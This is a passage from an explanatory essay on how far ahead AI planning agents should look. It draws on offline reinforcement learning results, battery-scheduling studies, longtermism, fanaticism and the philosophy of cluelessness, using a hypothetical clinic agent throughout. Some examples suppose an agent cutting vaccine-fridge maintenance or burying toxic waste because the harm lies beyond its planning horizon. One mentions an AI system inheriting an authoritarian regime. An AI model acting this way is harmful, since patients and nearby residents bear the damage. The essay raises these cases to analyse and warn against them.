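NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on three of them. Its overall average was lower than the best rival's in each group of datasets, narrowly on the D4RL movement tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and widely in the mazes (28.8 against 64.9). Many of its rivals combine short rollouts with penalties for unfamiliar actions. Short rollouts can evidently work well if something else keeps V from growing too high.

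The algorithm was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets whose records contained poor or varied behaviour, but on only 3 of the 15 whose records covered a narrow range of decent behaviour. The clinic's records are probably of the narrow kind, since it has always employed between four and eight nurses. Using fewer models also lowered the average score on the D4RL movement tasks, from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five.

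Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the agent on the real task, as is common in this field. A clinic could not do this without trying bad policies on patients. Ni and colleagues also advise that an uncertainty penalty can be added back where safety is critical.

### Choosing a horizon for a battery

de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, studied a planner that earns money by charging a battery when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. It receives new price forecasts every three hours and replans each time. They tested nine artificial price series, six batteries and five levels of forecast error.

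With perfect forecasts, looking further ahead raises revenue up to a point, called the effective horizon, and then makes no difference. With imperfect forecasts, revenue may peak earlier and then fall, and the horizon at which it peaks is the optimal horizon. The table gives the optimal horizon, in hours, on the series that most resembles Estonia's day-ahead market, where people trade electricity for the next day.

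| Time to charge fully | Almost perfect forecasts | Typical day-ahead error | Ten times that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 26 | 19 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 15 | 6 |

Looking far ahead helps most with slow batteries, because a decision to charge one commits it for many hours. The best planning horizon for them also shrinks the most when forecasts get worse. When forecast errors are large, the best horizon is short and almost the same for batteries that differ greatly in speed.

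The researchers then used real prices and forecasts from two Estonian markets. Prices are much harder to predict in the balancing market, which corrects sudden gaps between supply and demand. The losses below compare revenue at the optimal horizon with the lowest revenue among the longer horizons they tested.

| Time to charge fully | Day-ahead: optimal horizon | Day-ahead: loss | Balancing: optimal horizon | Balancing: loss |
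|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 0.2% | 4 hours | 6.4% |
| 2 hours | 7 hours | 9.0% | 4 hours | 78.7% |
| 4 hours | 10 hours | 5.4% | 5 hours | 43.7% |
| 6 hours | 18 hours | 1.0% | 5 hours | 34.6% |

Looking too far ahead therefore caused small losses in one market and severe losses in the other. The simulated trading ignored the balancing market's actual rules, so the percentages measure the effect of the forecasts rather than what a trader would have lost.

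Matching the average error of real forecasts was not enough to predict the best horizon. For the six-hour battery in the day-ahead market, the best horizon was 9 hours with the artificial forecasts but 18 hours with the real ones. The artificial errors grew steadily, while real day-ahead forecasts stayed accurate for longer. The best horizon therefore depends on the shape of the accuracy curve, as do the 1/(1 + at) weights on distant effects.

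Using the exact best horizon often made little difference to revenue. In one case, revenue was highest at 15 hours but almost as high at nine or ten. The researchers suggest that a business use the shorter horizon in such cases, which also saves computation. But for fast batteries with poor forecasts, revenue sometimes peaked sharply, and a horizon slightly too short could reduce it a lot.

These figures come from only two weeks of prices, with one set of random errors for each artificial forecast. The researchers also picked the best horizon using the same prices they used to measure revenue, so a trader who used it the following month would probably gain less. Their planner gave no value to charge left in the battery at the end of each plan. A good estimate of that value might make shorter horizons work better, particularly for slow batteries.

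### Setting and checking the horizon

The designer of the clinic's agent has to choose a rollout length, a discount factor and an estimate of what follows the rollout. These choices affect one another, so it makes sense to test them together:

1. Decide how long results matter to the clinic, and use that evaluation horizon to score every plan.
2. Divide the records into three parts. Fit a model to two of them and find the best plan for each combination of settings.
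3. Fit a separate model to the remaining part and use it to score those plans. Repeat this with each part left out in turn, and average the scores.
4. Choose the shortest horizon that scores about as well as the best, unless slightly shorter ones score much worse.
5. Repeat the test as records accumulate, because the best horizon should lengthen.

Jiang and colleagues selected discount factors in this way on their random problems. For each amount of data, the resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor, although no single factor was best for all amounts. They warn that the scores can be biased when the part left out is small. For example, a few months of records may contain no bad luck, which makes the world look more predictable than it is and can make a short-sighted plan score better than it should.

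Splitting the clinic's six years of records into three parts would give only two years in each, enough to compare horizons of a few months but not of several years. Records from similar clinics would help, especially if some of those clinics had tried the options under consideration.

V, the estimate of what follows the rollout, needs a separate check. The agent can value the same plan using rollouts of 6, 12 and 24 months with the same discount factor. If the model and V are both accurate, the three totals should agree. If the total keeps falling as the rollout gets longer, V is probably too high, or the model is too pessimistic about the later months. The clinic can find out which by comparing V and the model's forecasts with what happened after similar states in its records.

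None of these tests can detect harm that occurs after the rollout ends and is missing from V. Suppose the agent cancels maintenance on the vaccine fridges to save money, and the fridges fail in the tenth month. A six-month rollout could be perfectly accurate and show only the savings. V would include the failure only if the model tracked the fridges' condition and the records contained earlier breakdowns. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn that a model that predicts only the things its task rewards may omit facts that matter for safety, and they conclude that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". Shortening the horizon to six months would make the agent's forecasts more reliable but would not keep the vaccines from spoiling.

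## When distant stakes are large enough to outweigh poor foresight

A large enough effect can determine an agent's choice even if the agent foresees it poorly. The weight on a distant effect falls as forecasts get worse, but the value at stake may grow, so the result depends on which changes faster. Suppose the benefits of the clinic's training programme grew by 12 units every year, because each trained worker went on to train others. With a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t) on year t, the agent would count 60 units for year 10, 109 for year 100 and 119 for year 1,000, so poor foresight would never make the distant years unimportant.

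Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, apply this reasoning to the whole future of humanity. Strong longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of our actions today matter most. Humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion years. The obvious objection is that nobody can predict or influence events that far ahead.

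### A million dollars for public health or for preventing catastrophe

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests this objection by comparing two ways a charity could spend $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries. At about $3,000 per life saved and 30 healthy years per life, the money would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is research to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research that come more than 1,000 years from now.

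The first quantity to estimate is p, the amount by which the research raises humanity's chance of surviving those 1,000 years. Tarsney assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for the whole period, they could raise that chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic but uses it to make the objection as strong as possible.

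Later events can cancel the gain, so that it no longer matters whether the research worked. Humanity might die out anyway, or another intelligent species might have replaced it if it had died out earlier. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). Like the risk that a ministry cancels the clinic's programme, this chance belongs in E[V(t) | a], not in w(t).

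Tarsney's first growth assumption is that people stay on Earth, where each year of civilisation is worth 6 billion years of healthy life. Multiplying this by p gives 0.00012 healthy years for every year the difference lasts. If r is one in a million, the difference lasts a million years on average, and the research is worth about 120 healthy years, compared with 10,000 for public health.

The other assumption is that people begin to settle other stars in 1,000 years' time. They spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average star supports 300 million of them. The settled region is a sphere whose radius grows steadily, so the number of stars in it grows with the cube of time. The expected value in year t is then roughly proportional to

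t³ × e^(−rt)

The sum of this over all years is proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by 10 makes the research 10,000 times as valuable. The growth slows after about 1.3 million years, when the settlers reach the edge of the galaxy. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the value of public health.

| Yearly rate r | Average time until a cancelling event | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
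|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With settlement, the research is the better choice if r is below about 1 in 7,400, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obvious. Without settlement, r must be below about 1 in 83 million. That is very demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone be higher. Under more generous assumptions, where $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in 10 billion and a future civilisation on Earth is worth 100 times as much as today's, the research is the better choice whenever r is below 0.6% a year.

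Even if the stakes grow with the cube of time, an exponentially falling probability eventually outweighs that growth. The product t³ × e^(−rt) peaks at 3/r years, where r is the annual rate at which the probability falls. If r is 1 in 10,000, the peak comes at 30,000 years, and 99% of the value arrives within about 100,000 years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions.

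#### How much rests on unlikely scenarios

Nobody knows r, so an agent that maximises expected value has to average over its possible values, and the most favourable ones contribute most of the total. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that people settle the stars and that r is as low as one in a million, that possibility alone makes the research worth 47 times as much as public health. If there is also a small chance that future people surround stars with computers that each run 10²⁵ happy simulated lives, the multiple can reach about 160 billion.

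Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it does so only because of tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The advantage of the research may depend on scenarios with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less for a pessimist, or 10⁻⁸ or more for an optimist.

One reviewer of Tarsney's paper thought the probability of some of these scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make them irrelevant. Tarsney calls that overconfident but admits that the evidence does not settle the matter, and no forecasting record can show who is right.

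### Why some distant outcomes are easier to predict

Weighting by 1/(1 + at) assumes that every year adds errors to a forecast. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) describes an exception by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green. Nobody can say where the ball will be in an hour while it is still rolling, but if it drops into a hole, it will probably still be there tomorrow.

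A persistent state is a condition that tends to last once it comes about. Human extinction is the clearest example. To predict an act's effect on a persistent state in the distant future, an agent needs only to forecast which state the world will enter, perhaps quite soon, and estimate how long that state will last.

The clinic's agent could value a flood wall in the same way. Suppose the wall costs as much as the treatment programme, which is worth 100 units, and lowers the chance that a flood permanently closes the clinic next year by 5 percentage points. The clinic provides 100 units of benefit a year. Each year there is also a 2% chance that preventing the closure no longer matters, either because the clinic closes for another reason or because a new one would have replaced it by then. The benefit of preventing the closure therefore lasts 50 years on average, so the wall is worth 0.05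 × 100 × 50 = 250 units. The agent doesn't need to forecast patient numbers in year 40, but it does need a good estimate of the 2%, because at 10% a year the wall would be worth only 50 units.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many choices wash out, as they do in Webb's model when noise grows quickly, but they argue that society has some options whose effects last. The table gives their estimates of the lives saved or added per $100 under different assumptions about how many people will live in the future.

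| Spending | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets against malaria (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The lowest population estimate is 10 billion people per century for a million years. On that estimate, only AI safety spending is expected to do more good than spending on bednets, and it has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figure is based partly on an estimate of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The AI figure is based on the assumptions that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimates of this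 kind.

An institution can also be a persistent state. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian government that is the first to develop AI far more capable than people. It could use AI police to prevent rebellion and, when its leader dies, could hand power to an AI system with the same ideology. Such a regime might last as long as civilisation does.

#### Doubts about persistence

Few states last as long as extinction. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for improvements to institutions and values, because later generations can undo them or would have made them anyway. A reform that everyone would have adopted 50 years later makes only 50 years' difference, however long it survives.

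A state can also last without staying good. A civilisation might survive for millions of years but drift between good and bad governments, so saving it could be worth little on average. Tarsney thinks the good and bad periods are unlikely to cancel out almost exactly, but he finds this worry more compelling than doubts about whether we can influence survival at all.

The near forecast may also be poor. When an effect persists, distance adds no extra error, but an agent that misjudges the flood wall's effect on next year's risk will be wrong by the same proportion about every later year. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was little help in choosing between their estimates of extinction risk.

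### Acting on tiny probabilities

Suppose an agent can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" or "reckless" if it prefers such a gamble however small the chance, as long as the prize is big enough. Maximizing expected value is such a rule unless there is an upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

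Rejecting the gamble is hard to justify. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. Every trade looks excellent. But after 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, the chance of getting them is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

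Any way of ranking gambles must therefore do at least one of three things:

- accept the final ticket in place of the first (recklessness);
- refuse one of the trades, however much larger the prize, because of a tiny extra risk (timidity);
- hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

Maximising expected value also fits how people treat small risks. Greaves and MacAskill point out that it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, although the risk of dying is only about one in a million. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. But a single $10,000 donation might change the probability by only one in 10 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the worry about fanaticism is harder to dismiss in that case.

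Recklessness has problems besides conflicting with the intuition that the final ticket is worthless. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent following a reckless rule would prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any finite benefit. Such an agent could neglect every ordinary task to pursue a remote possibility of infinite value.

#### Ignoring very small probabilities

The opposite policy is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, an idea that goes back at least to a letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. It matches most people's intuitions, and it keeps an agent from acting on estimates that nobody can check. A forecaster would need the results of trillions of forecasts to test whether events rated at one in 50 trillion happen that often.

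The simplest version of the policy, though, gives different results depending on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so an agent that lists them separately would ignore them all. Ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range fixes this, but the revised rule is still timid.

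Timid rules can make a choice depend on things it cannot affect. For example, if value has an upper limit, and distant galaxies already contain enough happy lives to come close to it, helping hundreds of millions of people on Earth would add almost no value.

Small risks also add up. An agent that ignores any risk below one in a million, and takes risks just below that level in a million separate decisions, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Anyone who sets a risk threshold for an AI agent should therefore apply it to the agent's policy across all its decisions and copies, because every decision might fall below the threshold on its own.

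Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold would often fail to prevent fanaticism. Humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of dying out whatever one donor does, and the donor changes those chances by only a tiny amount. A rule against fanaticism would therefore have to ignore tiny changes in probability, which can give an agent circular preferences.

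Suppose an agent always prefers a guaranteed extra year of life to a 0.1% change in the probability of anything else. It faces 1,000 equally likely cases and will live another 1,001 years in each. Someone offers it one more year in every case if it gives up 1,001 years in the first. It accepts, since the loss has a probability of only 0.1%. It then accepts the same deal for the second case, the third and so on. After 1,000 deals, it has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001 in every case, so it is certain to live one year less than if it had refused them all.

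Tarsney favours the view that rationality does not require an agent to rank every long shot against every certain benefit, so an agent can rationally be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. This is a reasonable position for a person, but an AI agent still needs a rule for what to do when it cannot rank its options.

How much weight a small probability deserves seems to depend more on the evidence behind it than on its size. Records of many millions of journeys support the one-in-a-million risk of a bicycle ride. Tarsney's figure of one in 50 trillion comes from dividing a guess about humanity's collective power by the world's supply of labour. An agent that shrinks noisy estimates towards a prior would leave the cyclist's risk almost unchanged but could reduce an estimate like Tarsney's by a large factor, unless whoever supplied it had already allowed for the noise.

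### Hard cut-offs and falling weights

A planner with a 20-year horizon may give year 20 full weight, but it ignores every year after that. Suppose the clinic has to get rid of some drums of toxic waste. It can bury them for free or pay 50 units for safe disposal. Tests of how fast the drums rust show that they will start to leak into the district's well after 30 years. The leak will then do 10 units of harm a year for 50 years.

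| Rule | Harm the agent counts |
|---|---|
| Cut-off after 20 years | 0 |
| Weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t) | 80 |
| Weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 324 |
| Full weight for every year | 500 |

Only the agent with the cut-off would bury the drums. The third rule suits this case better than the other two because rust is much easier to predict than careers. The second rule uses the same weights here as for the clinic's training programme, where they reflect doubts about whether trained workers will stay, and a cut-off ignores both forecasts after the same date.

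Nuclear reactor waste is a more extreme case. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about 97% of it will remain after 1,000 years. That forecast is more reliable than most predictions about next year's politics. The harm is less certain because it depends on whether anyone lives near the site and knows what is buried there. An agent should discount the harm for those doubts, but the waste will still be there. Tarsney makes a similar point about a rustproof object buried deep underground, which will probably still be in place in a million years and is a poor way to improve the future only because it makes no difference to anyone.

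Uncertainty about the rate of decline is another reason to prefer a falling weight. Suppose an effect fades at either 1% or 10% a year, with equal probability. After 100 years, the expected share that remains is the average of 37% and almost nothing, or about 18%. An agent that used the average rate of 5.5% would expect only 0.4% to remain. The further ahead the agent looks, the closer the correct discount rate gets to the lowest possible rate, as Tarsney notes for an unknown r.

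An agent can still use a short rollout if V, its estimate of what happens afterwards, includes the buried drums.

A hard cut-off is especially risky for an agent that searches through many plans. If one type of drum would leak after 19 years and a slightly thicker one after 21, an agent that stops counting at 20 would treat the thicker drum as completely safe. If the agent instead weighted harm t years away by 1/(1 + 0.1t), the two-year delay would reduce each year's counted harm by only about 6%.

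## Whether we can know if an act's distant effects are good or bad

An agent deciding what to do with drums of toxic waste knows that a leak would be harmful. For many other distant effects, an agent can't tell whether to expect a benefit or a harm, so it doesn't know whether to count them for or against an act, whatever weight it gives them. Philosophers call this cluelessness and have discussed it mainly as an objection to consequentialism, but it is a problem for any agent that cares about consequences at all.

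### Why effects may not fade

In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) wrote that we can claim to calculate the effects of our actions only within an "immediate future". Nobody relies on forecasts beyond a few centuries, and most people are satisfied with securing a balance of good within a few years, months or days. Choosing this way is rational only if later effects don't usually reverse that balance. Moore hoped that effects spread out until only trifling changes remain, so that in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". But he admitted that nobody had proved this, and that without a proof we have no grounds for calling any act even probably right.

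Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, suggested that an act's remote effects fade like the furthest ripples on a pond after a stone drops in. He allowed for exceptions, such as Adam and Eve deciding whether to have children, where the effects never fade because the whole human race depends on the choice. The effects of an ordinary couple's choice do fade, at least if ecological limits determine the size of the population, because other families will have more descendants if the couple has none. Smart found it plausible that remote effects generally fade, but did not know how to prove it.

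The main reason to doubt that we can know whether an act's distant effects are good or bad is that even trivial acts change who is born. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other travellers by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who lives a different life and affects who is born next. The difference between two whole lives is usually much larger than the benefit of being helped across a road.

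We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. They partly offset each other, but Greaves points out that the typical size of the total still grows with the square root of their number. After 100 effects, the total is on average about 8 units from zero, and after 10,000, about 80. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

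### Lenman's objection

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used our ignorance of acts' distant effects to argue against consequentialism. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes his story of a bandit who raids a German village a century before the birth of Jesus and spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Hitler had about 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent going back to her generation, vastly more than the number of people then alive, so most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were probably his ancestors too.

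MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout from an ethics course, lays out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to these:

1. Many acts affect who is born, either directly or by leading to other acts that do.
2. Such acts probably have enormous effects that nobody can trace, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
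4. If consequentialism is true, we therefore have almost no idea whether most important acts are right, including Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust.
5. We do know that Hitler's decision was wrong.
6. Consequentialism is therefore false.

Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs the argument to reach a different conclusion, that consequentialism fails because a moral theory must be able to guide action. Chappell rejects that premise. The fate of the world still matters even if it depends on whether you pull a lever left or right and you can't find out which way saves it. Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, also suggests that consequentialists could accept widespread ignorance without giving up their theory. That may save the theory, but an agent must still choose without knowing the distant effects.

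The MIT handout discusses shortening the list of consequences by leaving out anything that results from other people's voluntary choices. This would leave out too much for an agent. The clinic's agent, for example, would have to ignore the nurses who leave for the capital after their training, because each chooses to go.

Shiller instead questions whether the effects are as large as Lenman supposed. If the world contains real chance, an act leaves many futures possible. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the probability of drawing any particular card if you shuffle fairly afterwards. Similarly, sparing the woman may have raised the probability that Hitler himself would be born without changing the probability that someone like him would be. Shiller's argument depends on whether events truly involve chance, which is an unsettled question in physics.

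### Why unknown effects need not change the choice

Steps 3 and 4 concern actual consequences, but an agent chooses by expected ones. Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, uses an example to show why this matters. A dictator lets you decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. An unseen coin toss determines whether another prisoner, Jones, shares Smith's fate or meets the opposite one. Jones has an even chance of surviving whatever you do, so sparing Smith saves 1.5 lives on average and condemning him saves 0.5.

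Norcross then adds seven million other prisoners. If a separate coin toss links each of them to Smith, your choice typically changes the number of survivors among them by about 2,600, up or down. The chance that sparing Smith saves more lives overall is only about 50.015%. But sparing him saves one more life on average, so the choice is as clear as it was with two prisoners.

Lenman thought that reasoning of this kind gives small effects too much importance. Suppose a commander must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. No military reason favours either, but landing at one of them would break a dog's leg. Lenman held that the dog's injury is at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach when the future of civilisation depends on the choice. Chappell answers that a reason's strength depends on what is at stake in absolute terms, so saving a life matters just as much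 when the act also has far larger unknown effects.

Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), concedes more to Lenman. Cowen thinks the example is persuasive mainly because a dog's leg matters so little. If one landing would kill 100 civilians, we should obviously choose the other. Similarly, someone who can't say whether Mozart or Beethoven was the greater composer would still be undecided after hearing one newly discovered Beethoven piano piece, but fifty new symphonies as good as the Fifth would settle the matter. Cowen therefore recommends giving more weight to large effects, such as stopping a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, and less to small ones.

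Cowen adds that we are rarely as ignorant as the commander. If one beach would be better in a windstorm, and the commander knows nothing else, even a small chance of a windstorm is a good reason to choose that beach.

Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), objects to Cowen's reply on the grounds that larger acts may also have larger hidden effects. Whether this matters depends on the hidden effects' average value. If it is zero, as with Norcross's prisoners, 100 lives should be enough to decide the matter, but so should the dog's leg. Otherwise, 100 lives may not be enough.

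Burch-Brown's own answer is to follow strategies based on statistical patterns. Nobody can trace all the consequences of one act, but some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. The clinic can know that districts with more vaccination have fewer deaths, even though it can't know whether a child it vaccinates will grow up to be a tyrant. This works for effects that people have recorded many times, but it helps less with effects centuries away, because nobody has a sample of them. It also works only if some of the hidden effects are good and others bad. If every vaccination had the same harmful side effect, the harm would add up over a million vaccinations instead of averaging out.

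### Simple cluelessness

Greaves separates distant effects that cancel in expectation from those that might not. In simple cluelessness, an agent has no more reason to connect a distant effect with one option than with the other. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If the agent gives each story probability p, and the dictator would do harm H, the two options differ in expected harm by pH − pH = 0. The same holds for every such pair of stories, so the agent can compare its options by their foreseeable effects alone.

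This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which an agent should give equal probabilities to possibilities when its evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle because it can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, which suggests a probability of 1/2 for red. It is also either red, green, blue, yellow or something else, which suggests 1/5.

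Greaves replies that this rules out only an unlimited version of the principle. If you know only that a coin has two sides, any probability other than 1/2 for heads seems arbitrary. Medical researchers also use a form of indifference when they begin their analysis with a "flat" prior, which favours no result in advance. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right limits in general, but thinks the principle clearly applies when two stories match in every detail except which act comes first.

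Chappell tries to do without the principle by arguing that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved unless someone can show how unknown effects would change that figure. But leaving unknown effects out of the total is the same as setting them to zero. Zero may be right, but an agent needs a reason to use it, and in simple cases the matching stories provide one.

### Complex cluelessness

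In complex cluelessness, the agent has reasons that point in different directions and do not match. Greaves gives three conditions:

- there is some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other;
- there is also some reason to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

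Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its value counts only the deaths it prevents among children under five. In Greaves's slides for a talk on the subject, a donation of about $3,000 saves one child, who gains about 60 years of healthy life. That comes to about $50 per year of healthy life, which is very cheap.

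Saving children also changes the size of the population. Each child adds one person for about 60 years and may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Even if the population grows, people disagree about whether this is good. The world may already have too many people for its resources, or it may have too few. Greaves thinks we can't rule out that the harm from a larger population exceeds the benefit to the child, but we can't be confident that it does.

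The bednets may have other systematic effects. Free health care from abroad might weaken the pressure on a government to provide its own. The slides add that saving lives may change how wealthy people are, which may change the risk of human extinction. Greaves is almost certain that these effects together are larger than the 60 years the child gains, but does not know whether they are good or bad.

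The principle of indifference doesn't apply here. The case that the world is overpopulated involves matters such as ecological damage, and the case that it is underpopulated is not the same argument with the options swapped. No sensible rule requires an agent to assign a claim a 50% probability just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

The clinic case involves both kinds of cluelessness. The training programme will change who sits next to whom in the waiting room, and so perhaps which couples meet and which children are born. The agent can ignore this effect, because funding treatment would also change who is born and the agent has no reason to prefer one set of children. The programme's effects on migration and local politics are harder to ignore. New families would add workers, for example, but also strain housing and water. These effects have identifiable causes, and the reasons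 to welcome them differ from the reasons to fear them, so the agent can't assume that they cancel out.

### A difference of degree

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, keeps the distinction but calls it somewhat vague and gradual.

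Even in the standard simple case, the effects of helping and not helping are not perfectly balanced. Friederich points out that if you help the old lady, you are more likely to be her friend in five years' time, or to have fallen in love with her son. Friederich still considers the case simple because you have no reason to think the unforeseeable effects of helping would tend to be substantially better or worse. This seems right. Helping makes a friendship more likely, but you have no idea whether the friendship would make a dictator more or less likely two centuries later, so those remote effects still cancel in expectation.

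Complex cluelessness is common in ordinary life. Greaves notes that her three conditions for it also fit decisions about going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree or giving up caffeine. Few people find such choices paralysing, so she suggests that either donors to charity worry too much about cluelessness, or the three conditions don't fully explain what troubles them.

An agent can still use a gradual distinction by comparing the disputed effects with the ones it can estimate. After shrinkage, with *a* at 0.1, the clinic's training programme leads treatment by 28 units. If every reasonable view of migration and politics puts their total effect between −10 and +20 units, training remains the better choice. If reasonable views range from −300 to +300, the lead of 28 doesn't show which option is better. Cowen's advice to concentrate on large benefits makes sense here, provided the range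 of disputed effects doesn't grow with the benefit.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich connects Greaves's distinction to the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation. A cause is sensitive if it would not have had its effect in slightly different circumstances. Helping the old lady could lead to the birth of a boy called Max, but only if thousands of other details of that day's traffic were also just right. A cause is insensitive if it would have its effect in many different circumstances. Pressing a light switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather, and smoking causes cancer in people with very different lives.

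Simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive causes, whose effects depend just as much on many other details. Friederich therefore thinks it arbitrary to hold one person responsible for Max's existence. Complex cluelessness usually involves causes that are at least somewhat insensitive, because an agent can have reasons to expect an effect only if it would occur fairly reliably.

Cluelessness can be simple even when an act reliably determines the outcome. Suppose Alice is on her way to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road, with no clue which branch leads to the harbour. Her choice reliably determines whether she catches the boat, but her cluelessness is simple because she has no reason to prefer either road.

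The distinction is useful because people can study insensitive causes. Friederich uses it to divide the worry about bednets into three:

- Saving lives in poor countries might lead to overpopulation and ecological collapse everywhere. Writers predicted this in 1948 and 1968, but life expectancy, extreme poverty and child mortality have improved greatly since then, and no collapse on that scale has happened.
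- The charity might have harmful side effects where it works. GiveWell examined four of these: mosquitoes becoming resistant to insecticide, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities, and skilled workers leaving more urgent jobs. It concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.
- One particular net might save a child who later becomes a brutal military leader. This depends on a long series of coincidences, so the cluelessness is simple and donors can ignore it.

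Friederich concludes that complex cluelessness is no fundamental obstacle to doing good in the near term. This is convincing for side effects that appear within a few years, which others can check as GiveWell did. It is less convincing for population. Several decades without a collapse are good evidence against the predictions of 1948 and 1968, but little evidence of whether a larger population will be better or worse over several centuries, or how it will affect the risk of extinction. Friederich says that donors can act on their considered view of the evidence, but complex cluelessness is the difficulty of forming such a view.

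### Acts that aim at the far future

Friederich reports that in a 2020 lecture, Greaves suggested instead choosing acts mainly for their expected long-term effects, such as lowering the risk of extinction. If the distant effects of bednets are unclear and more important than the near ones, it might be better to look for acts whose distant effects are clearly good.

Such acts are hard to find. Friederich's main example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. To lead to cooling, the research would have to show that the method works, persuade governments to consider it and produce a plan that someone carries out. But once governments see it as an option, they may make less effort to cut emissions, and the Earth could become warmer than if nobody had done the research. The particles would also change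 rainfall. All these effects are fairly insensitive, and nobody knows whether they would be good or bad overall.

Other efforts to prevent catastrophe could also backfire:

- Cutting stocks of nuclear weapons could weaken a country's ability to retaliate, which would make a first strike more tempting.
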